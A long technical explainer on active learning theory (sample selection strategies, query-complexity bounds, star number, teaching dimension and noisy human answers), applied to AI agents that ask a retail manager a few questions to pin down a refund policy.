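These methods rank differently depending on how many answers the learner can collect. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, found that typical cases work best when labels are few and that uncertain cases work best when there are many. Their method for small budgets, TypiClust, has three steps:

1. Train a network on the unlabelled images to obtain features in which similar images are close together.
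2. Divide the images into as many clusters as there will be labels, counting both old and new.
3. From each of the largest clusters without a label, choose the most typical image, meaning the one with the smallest average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours.

Hacohen and colleagues tested TypiClust on several image collections, mostly with one to ten new labels per category in each round. It beat random selection by a wide margin, while established methods, including BADGE, core-set selection and uncertainty sampling, matched random selection or did worse. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a model that also learned from unlabelled images reached 93.2% accuracy with ten labels chosen by TypiClust, which the researchers report as a 39.4% improvement over random selection.

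A barely trained model's poor uncertainty estimates can't fully explain why uncertainty sampling does badly. When a network trained on every CIFAR-10 label chose the images using its much more reliable uncertainty scores, the results were even worse than with ordinary uncertainty sampling.

Their theory offers another. Suppose 80% of cases are easy, with an error rate that falls as e^(−m) after m labels of that kind, and 20% are hard, with an error rate that falls as e^(−0.1m). At first, labeling an easy case reduces the total error more, because easy cases are common and the learner improves quickly on them. After four labels, there is little left to learn about easy cases, so labeling a hard case reduces the error more.

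Later work supports the general pattern but shows that the switch can come much later. Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026), in *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning*, divide learning into three phases, in which typical cases, then coverage, then uncertainty work best. They estimated where the phases changed:

| Images | Labels when coverage takes over | Labels when uncertainty takes over |
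|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 8,300 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 6,700 | 37,900 |
| CIFAR-100, with pretrained features | 700 | 11,000 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 7,000 | 10,000 |

With better features, the switch comes earlier because the model starts out more accurate. How well TypiClust works also depends heavily on the features. On a dataset of 100 image categories, it barely beat random selection when using one set of pretrained features but exceeded 50% accuracy when using another.

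Other results from 2026 are more mixed. In *BioDCASE* (2026), a benchmark of animal sounds with up to 500 labels per dataset, core-set selection scored 0.460 against 0.390 for random selection, and it also beat TypiClust. In *Sample-efficient end-to-end Optical Music Recognition through Active Learning* (2026), diversity sampling started out worse than random selection in one of two set-ups but quickly caught up with the best method. *Gradient-Discrepancy Acquisition for Pool-Based Active Learning* (2026) found that methods that account for diversity gave modest early gains, which faded as labels accumulated.

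Some researchers have tried to avoid having to guess which phase applies. Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024), in *Uncertainty Herding*, score a set by how well it covers the pool, giving uncertain cases more weight:

score = average over the pool of [uncertainty of x × similarity of x to the nearest selected case]

Their method first calibrates the model, so a poor model gives almost every case the same uncertainty and the method chooses by coverage alone. As labels accumulate, the method counts only very close cases as similar, and uncertainty becomes the main factor in its choices. It matched or beat the best alternatives in nearly all their tests, with both small and large budgets. An earlier proposal, *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023), tested whether a budget was low or high before choosing a method, but Bae and colleagues got inconsistent results when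 they tried to replicate it.

Typical cases miss rare categories. *k-Volume* (Tron, Celisse and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by picking cases at random but giving more weight to those whose nearest neighbours are far away. This evens out the selection between crowded and sparse regions, so orders from business accounts would be more likely to be picked than their share of 10 in 10,000 implies.

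A dozen answers from a principal is very few by any of these standards, but the refund agents shouldn't just show typical orders. The image models had to learn every category from labels, whereas the agents already have eight readings that agree on 87% of orders. The most typical orders are probably among those, and the principal's verdict on them would add nothing unless the agents had missed a reading. The agents should use EIG to decide which questions to ask, then pick a typical order for each one. For question 1, that means an order from a customer with an ordinary long record, rather than one with sixty claims and three addresses. If a language model wrote the readings and estimated their probabilities, the EIG scores are less reliable, which is a reason to give more weight to coverage.

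### When many agents raise the same doubt

Suppose 40 subordinate agents share the retailer's orders, so each handles 250 a week. On average, an agent sees 20 orders that raise doubts about the promised date and 12 or 13 that raise doubts about earlier claims. Even if every agent asks only once about each question it encounters, the principal gets about 90 queries when three would be enough. The copied digits in BatchBALD's test created the same kind of waste, although copies of an image are easier to recognise than 40 agents' descriptions of one doubt.

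A coordinating agent can combine the doubts before anything reaches the principal:

1. Each subordinate files the facts of the doubtful order and the verdicts it is considering. It holds the order or takes a step that it can reverse.
2. The coordinator works out the verdict on each order under every reading and groups the orders that divide the readings in the same way.
3. It searches the logs for other orders that belong in each group, since an agent that is confident in a wrong reading won't report a doubt.
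4. It picks a typical order with clean records to represent each group, then chooses which groups go on the list by their joint value.
5. When the principal answers, the coordinator updates the shared probabilities and sends them to every agent, along with the case and the verdict. The agents then decide the held orders, and any that are still in doubt go back to step 2.

Grouping by verdict is safer than grouping by wording. "Possible abuse" might refer to a long claims record or a suspicious address, and two agents might describe the same problem as "late parcel" and "revised delivery date".

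The size of a group shows how many decisions depend on the answer, but it is not evidence for either side. If all 40 agents run on the same model, their agreement that nine claims looks like abuse is closer to one opinion than to 40. The coordinator should therefore not change the probabilities until the principal answers.

Step 5 passes down the case itself because a summary can leave out the limits on where the answer applies. For example, DoubleAgents turned one reply about one professor into the rule "Zoom is allowed". In a hierarchy, each level that rewrites such a rule could broaden it further.

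### When similar cases need different answers

Grouping works only if one answer applies to the whole group. Sener and Savarese's theorem makes a similar assumption, that the right answer changes gradually with distance. But policies often have sharp limits. If the principal's limit is ten claims, A's customer gets a refund with nine claims, but B's customer doesn't with eleven. None of the eight readings includes that limit, so the coordinator would put A and B in one group and apply A's answer to both.

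Cases can also differ in ways the readings don't cover. Two customers may each have nine claims, one because the local depot loses parcels and the other because they claim on every expensive order. A principal who cares about the reason would treat them differently, but all eight readings lead to the same decision for both. Changing the similarity measure won't separate the two cases if the order records don't include the reason.

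The simplest protection is to show a second case from each large group, as different from the first as possible. B adds no information to A if the eight readings are complete, but it adds 0.38 bits if the agents allow a 10% chance that the limit lies between nine and eleven claims and divide the remaining 90% equally between "refund both" and "refuse both". If the two answers differ, the coordinator should split the group and ask what separates the cases. Matching answers make a hidden limit between the two cases less likely, but they don't rule out one elsewhere, such as at twenty claims.

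The second case also helps catch a careless answer, which matters more when one verdict decides hundreds of orders. A sensible weekly list for the retailer would be C, A, D and a case where the customer has far more claims than the one in A. A different version of C could come next. Only ten orders a week involve business accounts, so a second question about them is hard to justify unless mistakes there are unusually expensive.

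## How few cases suffice when answers are reliable

Reliable answers to A, C and D identify the principal's reading among the retailer's eight, and no two cases could. Two yes-or-no answers have only four possible outcomes, so at least two of the eight readings would give the same answers. In general, q answers have 2^q possible outcomes, so singling out one of N readings takes at least log₂ N answers, rounded up. The minimum is 3 for 8 readings, 7 for 100 and 20 for a million.

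This minimum applies to every method of choosing cases, but how close a method can get to it depends on the intent. Some intents need only a few answers, while others require asking about almost every kind of case. The theory assumes that the right reading is on the list and that the principal never answers wrongly.

### Allowing a small error

The retailer may not need the exact reading. Two readings that differ only on business accounts lead to different verdicts on 0.1% of decisions, so a retailer that accepts an error of 1% can treat them as one. The covering number, N(ε), is the size of the smallest set of readings such that every reading on the list is within ε of at least one in the set.

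| Acceptable error | Covering number | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 3 |
| 1% | 4 | 2 |
| 6% | 2 | 1 |

At 6%, only the promised date matters, because being wrong about both earlier claims and business accounts affects 5.1% of decisions.

Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis (1990) proved in *Active Learning Using Arbitrary Binary Valued Queries* that log₂ N(ε) answers, rounded up, are necessary and sufficient for a procedure that makes no random choices. A procedure that may fail with probability δ still needs at least log₂((1−δ)N(2ε)) answers. Even allowing a failure probability of one half lowers this bound by only one answer.

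Their result allows any yes-or-no question, including "Is your reading one of these four?" A principal who judges concrete cases can't answer that, and the pool may contain no case that splits the readings evenly. If the pool held only eight cases like F, each with a refusal that points to a different reading, the agents might need seven answers instead of three.

### Binary search for a limit

The most favourable intent is a single limit on a single feature. Suppose the principal refunds every order that is more than a certain number of hours late, and the agents don't know the number. They can find it by binary search:

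1. Sort the week's orders from earliest to latest.
2. Show the principal the order in the middle of the range where the limit might lie.
3. If the principal refunds it, keep the earlier half of the range. Otherwise, keep the later half.
4. Repeat until the range is small enough.

After seven answers, the range contains 1/128 of the orders, or 0.8%, so the agents will be wrong on fewer than 1% of decisions wherever they place the limit within it. Ten answers bring the error below 0.1%, and fourteen settle all 10,000 orders.

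Random orders are much less efficient because most of them fall far from the limit. The agents would need about 150 for a 95% chance of locating the limit to within 1%, and about 1,500 for 0.1%. Dasgupta's *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* uses this example to show how much choosing the orders can reduce the number of answers needed. For an error of ε, that number grows like 1/ε with random orders and like log(1/ε) with chosen ones.

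Binary search needs each answer before it can pick the next case, which is awkward for a principal who reviews a fixed list once a week. A list of nine evenly spaced orders divides the range into ten parts, and a second list of nine divides one of those into ten again. The totals for reaching 1% are:

| Lists | Cases in total |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 11 |
| 7 | 7 |

Black, Mazumdar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions* that a family of rules built from such limits behaves in the same way. For one limit, r rounds of questions require on the order of r × n^(1/r) answers, where n is the number of orders. Adding the second and third rounds gives most of the reduction in answers.

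### Several weighted features

When a rule adds up several weighted features, the agents can't rank the orders in advance, because the ranking depends on the weights. Balcan and Long (2012), in *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions*, show that a similar search still works under certain conditions. Their algorithm first estimates the weights, then asks only about cases whose total score is close to the dividing line. It uses the answers to improve the estimate, then repeats the process with cases even closer to the line.

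The band can shrink because two sets of weights that nearly agree give different verdicts mostly on cases close to the line. Each round cuts the error by a constant factor and takes a number of answers roughly proportional to d, the number of features. The total is on the order of:

(d + log(1/δ) + log log(1/ε)) × log(1/ε)

For a learner that chooses its cases, the main term in the number of answers needed is d log(1/ε), where d is the number of features and ε is the acceptable error. A passive learner, which gets random cases, needs on the order of d/ε answers. With eight features and an acceptable error of 5%, the main terms are 8 × log₂ 20 ≈ 35 for chosen cases and 8/0.05 = 160 for random ones. At an error of 1%, they are 53 and 800. Both formulas leave out constants, so 35 isn't an estimate of how many answers to collect, but the number needed grows much faster for random cases as the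 acceptable error shrinks.

The result also depends on the shape of the data. Balcan and Long assume a log-concave distribution, such as a bell curve or an even spread over a convex region, although they extend the proof to mixtures of clusters that aren't too far apart. They also assume that the dividing line passes through the origin, so once the features are centred, an average order is borderline. Refund data may break both assumptions. Business accounts could form a distant cluster, and the average order probably isn't borderline.

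### Splitting a list that has no natural order

If a language model wrote the readings as separate policies, the agents may not be able to sort them. They can still choose the case that divides the remaining probability among the readings most evenly. When answers are reliable, this greedy rule picks the same case as expected information gain (EIG), because an even split has the highest entropy.

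Greedy splitting doesn't always produce the shortest series of questions, and finding the shortest is computationally hard for long lists. Dasgupta proved that greedy splitting can't be too far behind. If the best strategy needs Q\* answers on average, greedy splitting needs at most:

4 × Q\* × ln(1 / probability of the least likely reading)

For eight equally likely readings, the multiplier is 4 ln 8 = 8.3, which gives an upper limit of 25 answers. The pool has only seven cases and greedy splitting needs three, so the guarantee is not useful here. It is more informative for long lists, where the multiplier grows slowly and reaches 28 for 1,000 equally likely readings.

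When the probabilities are equal, *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation* (2019) improves the multiplier to the order of log N / log C, where C is the average number of answers the best strategy needs. Greedy splitting is therefore closest to the best strategy, in relative terms, when even the best strategy needs many answers.

Very unequal probabilities weaken Dasgupta's guarantee. A single reading with a probability of one in a million raises the multiplier to 55. One of Dasgupta's constructions has 2n + 1 readings, with probabilities ranging from one half down to 1/2^(n+1). The best strategy there needs fewer than three answers on average, while greedy splitting needs at least n/2. A language model could produce starting probabilities that are nearly as unequal, which is another reason to start with equal ones.

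Neither guarantee tells a builder whether the best strategy is itself short. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, gives two conditions under which greedy splitting needs only a constant times log₂ N answers:

- **Balance.** Some mix of cases exists on which every reading refunds about half and refuses about half.
- **Small steps.** The agents can move from any case to any other through a chain of cases, with at most k readings changing their verdict at each step.

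If most of the remaining readings would refund one case and most would refuse another, the majority must change somewhere along a chain of cases between them. If only a few readings switch at each step, a case near that change must split them almost evenly. For limits on one feature, k is 1, because moving to the next order changes the verdict of only one possible limit. Nowak's formula then gives at most 12 answers for 100 possible limits, compared with 7 for binary search.

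A poor value from this formula doesn't prove that the search will be slow. *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems* (2018) describes problems where k is at least on the order of √N, which makes the bound very loose.

### How quickly the doubtful cases run out

The Cohn-Atlas-Ladner algorithm, which asks about any case on which the surviving readings disagree, needs a different analysis. Its cost depends on whether being nearly right leaves only a few cases in doubt. The disagreement coefficient, θ, measures this as follows:

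1. Choose a small share of decisions, r.
2. Collect every reading that departs from the right one on at most that share.
3. Find the share of decisions on which at least one of those readings departs from the right one.
4. Divide that share by r. The coefficient is the largest value this ratio takes for any r above the acceptable error.

For a limit on one feature, the readings within r of the right one set the limit at most r too low or r too high. Together they leave 2r of the decisions in doubt, so θ is 2. For the eight refund readings, the ratio of decisions in doubt to r is largest when r is 8%. All three questions are then in doubt, and they cover 13.1% of decisions, so θ is about 1.6.

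*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) summarises the resulting bound. The algorithm needs at most θ × d answers, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in 1/ε and 1/δ. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases for which the readings together give every possible combination of verdicts. It is 1 for a single limit and 3 for the refund readings, because A, C and D can receive all eight combinations. When θ stays small, a more accurate result requires only a few more answers.

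Balcan and Long point out that, for weighted features, the number of questions often grows faster with the number of features when a method asks even if only a few readings disagree than when it uses their narrowing band.

### One exception among a hundred kinds

Suppose the retailer sells 100 kinds of product, each making up 1% of its orders. The principal refunds late deliveries of every kind, with at most one exception, perhaps made-to-order furniture. There are 101 readings, so the counting bound is only seven answers.

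No way of choosing single cases comes close to that. If the agents ask about a late toaster and the principal refunds it, they rule out only one of the 101 readings. A question about any one product has an EIG of 0.08 bits. If there is no exception, the agents need all 100 answers to be certain. If there is one and it is equally likely to be any product, they find it after about 50 questions on average. With random sampling, it would take about 520 orders on average to see every product at least once. Choosing the cases reduces that by a factor of about five, but still requires far more questions than one manager will answer.

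If the right reading has no exception, each of the other 100 readings differs from it on only 1% of decisions. But on every decision, one of them differs from it, so the disagreement coefficient θ is 100.

Dasgupta's version of this example places the cases on a circle. A straight line can separate any one point on a circle from all the others, so a weighted sum of two features, with an adjustable cut-off, can make any one case the exception. That is why Balcan and Long need their assumptions about the data. Even if the agents may be wrong about k of m cases, some intents still require on the order of m/k answers.

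The number of questions the agents must ask therefore depends on how small an exception the retailer cares about. If the retailer accepts an error of 1%, the agents can assume there is no exception and ask nothing, but otherwise they may have to ask about nearly every product.

Larger exceptions are much easier to find. Suppose the 100 kinds are price bands, and the exception covers at least ten neighbouring bands. Asking about every tenth band finds it within ten answers, and binary searches for its two edges take about eight more.

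### The star number and teaching dimension

Hanneke and Yang use the star number to measure how easily exceptions to an intent can go unnoticed. It is the largest number s for which there are s cases, a central reading and s other readings, where each other reading differs from the central one on exactly one of the s cases, and no two differ from it on the same case.

| What the principal's intent may be | Star number |
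|---|---|
| A limit on one feature | 2 |
| One of the eight refund readings | 3 |
| An exception covering at least a tenth of a scale | 20 to 22 |
| At most one exception among 100 separate kinds | 100 |
| An exception of any width on a continuous scale | Infinite |
| A weighted sum of two or more features with a free cut-off | Infinite |

In the worst case, the agents need at least on the order of s or 1/ε answers, whichever is smaller. If s is finite, the number of answers needed eventually grows only like log(1/ε). If s is infinite, it grows like 1/ε, as it does for a passive learner. The worst case includes the least favourable mix of orders, so a weighted sum can still be easy to learn from well-behaved data.

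Hanneke and Yang also found that almost every earlier measure of active learning's difficulty, including the disagreement coefficient, equals the star number in the worst case, up to a cap set by the acceptable error or the pool size.

The teaching dimension is another of these measures, and the easiest to use in practice. Suppose a teacher already knows the principal's reading and wants to prove it to the agents with as few cases as possible. The teaching dimension is the number of cases needed for the reading that is hardest to prove. For a limit on one feature, two cases are enough, one just on each side of the limit. When there is at most one exception, and it is made-to-order furniture, one case is enough to prove it. But proving that there is no exception takes all 100 cases, so the teaching dimension is 100.

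A builder can estimate how many cases are needed before involving the principal. The builder takes a few plausible readings of what the principal wants, including the simplest, and lists for each the fewest cases that would rule out every rival. If a reading with a long list turns out to be the right one, no method of selecting cases can make the questioning short.

A short list also leads to a procedure, which Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, trace to work by Tibor Hegedűs in 1995. The agents find the majority verdict of the remaining readings on every case. They then ask the principal about a small set of cases, chosen so that at most one reading matches the majority on all of them. If the principal disagrees with the majority on any of these cases, at least half of the remaining readings are ruled out. If not, at most one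 is left. With sets of t cases, the search takes at most about t × log₂ N answers.

The majority's verdicts may not match any single reading, so this procedure uses the extended teaching dimension, which also covers such sets of verdicts. For questions about cases in a pool, Hanneke and Yang proved that the ordinary and extended teaching dimensions have the same worst-case value.

### Asking for more than a verdict

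The result for isolated exceptions applies when the principal only approves or refuses cases from a pool. Richer answers or questions can change it.

One option is for the principal's answer to identify which rule applied. Black and colleagues study policies that divide cases into k boxes, each defined by a lower and an upper limit on each of d features. Each box has its own label and contains all the cases with that label and no others, so there can be no exceptions in the middle of a group. Labelling a pool of n cases exactly then takes on the order of kd log(n/kd) answers, or on the order of d + log n if the boxes are the end points of a small decision tree.

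For 10,000 orders and eight features, these formulas give about 150 cases for two boxes and 21 for a small tree, again ignoring constants. The number of cases for trees may grow exponentially with the number of end points, so the figure of 21 applies only to short policies. Each end point also needs its own label. If several share the verdict "refuse", a tree can contain isolated exceptions, and the number of cases can rise to the order of n. The refund agents could therefore ask the principal to select a ground for each refusal, such as "not late" or "too many claims".

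*Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) lets the learner ask which of two cases is further on the approved side, as well as asking for verdicts. With two features, this reduces the number of answers needed for n cases from the order of n to the order of log n. In each round, the algorithm asks for verdicts on 30 random cases, then uses up to 30 comparisons to find the approved case and the refused case closest to the line between approval and refusal. Those answers have at least an even chance of settling half of the remaining cases. At up to 60 questions a round, 10,000 orders would still take several hundred answers, so the result is more useful for showing how the number of answers grows with the number of cases than for helping a single principal.

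With three or more features, comparisons help only if the features have limited precision or no case is too close to the line. Refund data may meet the first condition, since claims and days late are usually small whole numbers. Otherwise, a pool can require on the order of n answers even with comparisons. Kane and colleagues prove this by constructing exceptions that leave the ranking of the cases unchanged. A rule against refunding made-to-order furniture could be such an exception, because the principal might rank two late sofas by how long each customer waited and never mention that neither gets a refund.

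Wang and Dughmi study learners that can write their own cases. With two weighted features, this reduces the number of cases needed from the order of 1/ε to log(1/ε). A rule that refuses only one order at the edge of the pool must also refuse more extreme orders in the same direction. The pool may contain no such orders, but the agents can invent some and search among them. An exception of any width on a single scale is still hard to find, because no case outside the exception reveals it.

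With invented cases, too, learning can take many more answers than teaching. Wang and Dughmi construct a set of readings in which two invented cases are enough to prove any reading, yet a learner needs a number of answers that grows like a power of 1/ε, because the learner has to search for the two cases a teacher would already know. Wang and Dughmi conjecture that learning is fast exactly when a fixed number of invented cases can always eliminate half of the remaining possibilities, but have proved this only in part.

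**Naming the exceptions.** The agents can also ask about many products at once:

| Question | Answers needed at worst | What the principal has to do |
|---|---|---|
| "Would you refund this late toaster?" | 100 | Judge one case |
| "Is there an exception among these 50 products?" | 7 | Check up to about 50 products for each answer |
| "Which of these 100 products, if any, are exceptions?" | 1 | Check the whole list |

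The second question reaches the counting bound because each answer can eliminate half of the readings. The third gets below it because the answer isn't limited to yes or no. But both questions leave the searching to the principal. Kane and colleagues warn that very rich questions can work poorly with people, and cite Lang and Baum's experiment with unrecognisable characters. A manager who reads through 100 products may overlook an exception, so an exception the manager names is better evidence than a blank answer.

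A more natural version is to show the principal what the agents plan to do and ask for a case that the plan gets wrong. Learning theorists call this an equivalence query. It works well if the principal can easily think of counterexamples, and the agents can help by grouping the products, with the most expensive first. The agents should then show a concrete case for each exception the principal names, because "furniture" could mean all furniture or only the made-to-order kind.

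### When a few cases are enough

A short series of questions is realistic when an intent has most of these properties:

- At the acceptable error, it leaves only a few distinct readings.
- The verdict changes in a regular way, such as once along a scale.
- Any exception that matters covers a substantial share of decisions, or the principal can name it.
- The pool contains, or the agents can write, cases that divide the remaining readings fairly evenly.

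The refund policy can meet all four even if question 1 involves a number. Suppose the manager stops refunding at some limit between 1 and 31 earlier claims, or has no limit. That gives 32 possibilities, and with two possible answers each for the promised date and business accounts, there are 32 × 2 × 2 = 128 readings. The counting bound is seven answers, which the agents can reach by using five for a binary search over the number of claims, one for C and one for D.

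If one of 100 products might also be an exception, there are 12,928 readings. The counting bound rises only to 14 answers, but asking about one product at a time could take 107 in total. If the manager could mark exceptions on a product list, the agents would need the original seven answers, the marked list, and one more case to confirm any exception.

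## How many cases are needed when answers are noisy or change

The counts in the previous section assume that the principal never answers wrongly. Seven answers can single out one of 128 readings, but if each answer has a 6% chance of being wrong, all seven will be right only 65% of the time. If each has a 20% chance of being wrong, all seven will be right only 21% of the time. A procedure that eliminates readings can't recover from a wrong answer.

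The number of extra questions needed depends on why answers go wrong. If the principal slips at random, a handful is usually enough. It can take far more if the principal changes their mind partway or follows a rule that isn't on the list of candidates, and more questions of the same kind may not help.

### Random slips

Suppose every answer is wrong with probability p, whatever the case, and slips are independent of one another. Even the best yes-or-no question then gives at most

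1 − H(p) bits

where H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The same calculation gave case G its 0.53 bits. The limit is 0.67 bits at an error rate of 6% and 0.28 bits at 20%. To settle the three bits of the refund example with near certainty, the agents need at least about 5 answers at 6% and 11 at 20%. For the policy with 128 readings, the minimum rises from 7 answers to 11 or 26.

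The simplest remedy for noisy answers is to ask each question three times and take the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three answers are wrong. If each answer is independently wrong with probability p, this happens with probability 3p²(1−p) + p³, so an error rate of 20% falls to 10.4%, and a rate of 6% falls to about 1%.

A fixed number of repeats wastes answers when the first few agree. At an error rate of 20%, each "refund" multiplies the odds in favour of refunding by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each refusal divides them by 4. Only the difference between the number of refunds and the number of refusals matters, so the agents can keep asking until it is large enough. The table gives the chance of getting all three refund questions right.

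| How the agents ask each question | 6% slips | 20% slips |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 83%, with 3 answers | 51%, with 3 answers |
| Three times, following the majority | 97%, with 9 answers | 72%, with 9 answers |
| Until one verdict leads by two | 99%, with 6.8 answers on average | 83%, with 8.8 answers on average |
| Until one verdict leads by three | 99.9%, with 10.2 answers on average | 95%, with 14.5 answers on average |

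At 20% slips, a majority vote with a fixed number of answers would need 11 per question, or 33 in all, to reach 95%.

A question is worth repeating only if its answer affects enough decisions. If the principal slips on 20% of answers, asking once about the promised date leads to an average of 160 wrong decisions a week, while asking three times and taking the majority answer reduces that to 83. For the question about business accounts, the two extra answers reduce the weekly average from two wrong decisions to one.

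Repeats also help less if the slips are related. Suppose half of the 20% comes from a misunderstanding that makes the principal give the same wrong answer every time. A majority of three is then wrong 13% of the time, and no number of repeats can bring this below 10%. Asking about B a few days after A is better than showing A again, because the principal is less likely to repeat the earlier answer from memory. But if the two answers differ, the agents can't yet tell whether the principal slipped or has a limit between nine and eleven claims.

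### How often people change their answers

Error rates of 6% and 20% are realistic for hard moral choices. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of children and past violent crimes. Participants made 60 choices per session, with about two days between sessions. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise the pairs. The results cover the 404 people who completed three to five sessions and passed the attention checks.

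On average, participants departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features split two against two or four against four. If the departures were independent, two answers to the same pair would differ 11% to 32% of the time, so one contradiction is weak evidence that a person's views have changed.

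These figures measure consistency, and a person can be consistently wrong. They may also overstate consistency, since about two-thirds of the 1,227 participants who passed the attention checks did not complete three sessions. But the participants were laypeople judging imaginary patients at roughly three choices a minute. A manager who knows the refund business might be more consistent, though nobody has tested that.

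Carelessness doesn't seem to explain all the changes. People who weighed more features changed their answers more often, and people who took longer to decide changed theirs somewhat more often.

Keswani and colleagues also trained models to predict each person's choices. They sorted participants by how steady their answers were and by how well models trained on different sessions agreed. A neural network's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unsteady on both measures than for the 147 who were steady on both. The gap was 5 points for a fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's answers together, but GPT-2 did worse than the individual models for every group.

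Part of this gap would remain even if learning were perfect, because the researchers scored the models against the participants' own answers. When a person gives the opposite answer one time in five, a perfect model of their views will look wrong one time in five. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much less accurately the models learned the unsteady participants' views.

### Close cases get the least reliable answers

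The same study measured how difficult each repeated pair was for each person. It fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the person's other choices and treated a smaller gap between the two patients' scores as a harder choice. People changed their answers more often on harder pairs. This could be partly circular, since erratic answers lead to small estimated weights and so to small gaps. But people also changed their answers more often on pairs that the researchers had designed in advance to involve more trade-offs.

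Uncertainty sampling and Zhao and Jun's rule select cases with these small gaps, where answers are least reliable. But the agents can often learn the same thing from a clearer case.

Take the strict and lenient readings from the earlier example of weighted features, which subtract 0.3 and 0.1 for each earlier claim. The agents could show either of these pairs:

| First order | Second order | Chance of choosing the first: strict, lenient | EIG |
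|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days late, 2 claims | 6 days late, 7 claims | 62%, 38% | 0.04 bits |
| 4 days late, 2 claims | 16 days late, 32 claims | 95%, 5% | 0.72 bits |

The agents' averaged prediction is 50/50 for both pairs, so uncertainty sampling can't distinguish them. But the principal finds the second pair easy under either reading. The agents should look for cases where the readings give strong but opposite predictions, and avoid cases that are close under every reading.

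This works only while the remaining readings are far apart. If their limits differ by just one claim, the only orders that can distinguish them are right next to the limit, where the principal is least consistent. The agents may then have to accept an imprecise limit.

Zhu shows why any learner that keeps asking while it is uncertain can need many answers on near-even cases, even though either verdict is about as good. If the chance of a refund on one case differs from 50% by τ, finding the more likely verdict takes on the order of log(1/δ)/τ² answers, where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. The factor 1/τ² is about 11 for a principal who refunds such orders 80% of the time and 400 for one who refunds them 55% of the time. For case E, τ is zero, so the learner never finishes.

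The overall cost therefore depends on how common such cases are. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, study noise that can be arbitrarily close to 50/50, particularly near the line between the two verdicts, provided that such cases are rare. A number α between 0 and 1 describes how rare they are, with higher values meaning fewer. Learning from random cases takes on the order of

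(d + log(1/δ)) / ε^(2−α)

answers, where d is the VC dimension and ε is how much worse than the best reading the result may be. At ε = 1%, the factor 1/ε^(2−α) is close to 100 when near-even cases are almost absent, 1,000 when α is one half, and close to 10,000 when they are common.

Choosing cases can still help a great deal when answers become less reliable near the line, as in the Bradley-Terry model. *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (2025) assumes this kind of noise and lets the learner ask about the same case several times. It gives an example in which learning from chosen cases takes exponentially fewer answers than learning from random ones.

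### When no reading fits

None of the eight readings fits a manager who counts a long claims record as abuse only on expensive orders. If 200 of the 500 weekly orders with long records are expensive, the agents' best option from their list is to refund all 500, which is wrong on the 200 expensive orders, or 2% of all 10,000 decisions. Refusing all 500 is wrong on the other 300, or 3%.

The manager makes no mistakes here, but the answers look noisy to the agents. A random order with a long record gets a refund 60% of the time. If the agents eliminate readings after one answer, there is a 40% chance that they see an expensive order and keep the worse reading. They need answers on about 65 orders with long records for a majority vote to identify the better reading with 95% confidence. If they drew from the whole week's orders, they would need about 1,300, because only one in 20 involves a long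 record.

In this agnostic setting, the best reading's own error is usually written β, here 2%, and ε now means the additional error the agents will accept beyond β. In 2006, Matti Kääriäinen showed that arbitrary noise limits what active learning can save. The resulting lower bound, on the order of (β/ε)² answers, has a simple explanation:

1. Suppose two readings disagree on a share of decisions of about 2β, and the principal sides with each on roughly half of them.
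2. If the better reading's overall advantage is ε, its lead on the disputed decisions is only ε/2β.
3. Detecting a small lead takes a number of answers proportional to one over its square, as with a slightly biased coin. That gives the order of (β/ε)².

Few of the decisions a passive learner sees are disputed, so it needs about 1/β times as many answers as an active learner. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) settled the number a passive learner needs, up to constants. When ε is small, the dominant term is β(d + log(1/δ))/ε².

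Whether choosing cases always beats this was an open question for two decades. Earlier general guarantees multiplied the leading term for active learning by a factor such as the disagreement coefficient. When that factor was large, as it can be with isolated exceptions, it could cancel the saving. In 2025, Hanneke, in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, proved that the factor is unnecessary. For every set of readings, the leading term for active learning is smaller than the passive one by a factor proportional to β, which makes it:

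β²(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

For the refund readings, d is 3. With 95% confidence, the natural logarithm of 1/δ is also about 3, so the bracket is 6. If the agents accept an additional error of 1%, the leading terms are:

| Best reading's error (β) | Random cases | Chosen cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,200 | 24 |
| 5% | 3,000 | 150 |
| 20% | 12,000 | 2,400 |

These figures omit constants, so 24 isn't a forecast. The direct calculation for the manager's rule gave about 65 answers for just one question. In the table, the advantage of choosing cases shrinks from a factor of 50 to a factor of 5 as the best reading gets worse. A less demanding target helps much more than a better selection method, since accepting an additional error of 5% reduces the 2,400 to 96.

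"Always better" applies only to the leading term. If β is zero, that term vanishes, but the previous section's search for one exception among 100 products still takes up to 100 answers. Hanneke and Yang found that under heavy noise, all problems with the same VC dimension need roughly the same number of answers in the worst case, so the differences between easy and hard intents largely disappear.

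The 2025 algorithm separates noisy regions from the rest, as Hanneke and colleagues explain. They use a similar strategy for random cases, looking for two readings that have nearly the same error so far but disagree on many cases. Each reading must be wrong on about half of those cases, so the region where they disagree is noisy. The algorithm sets that region aside and learns the rest. For the retailer, this would isolate the 500 orders with long records.

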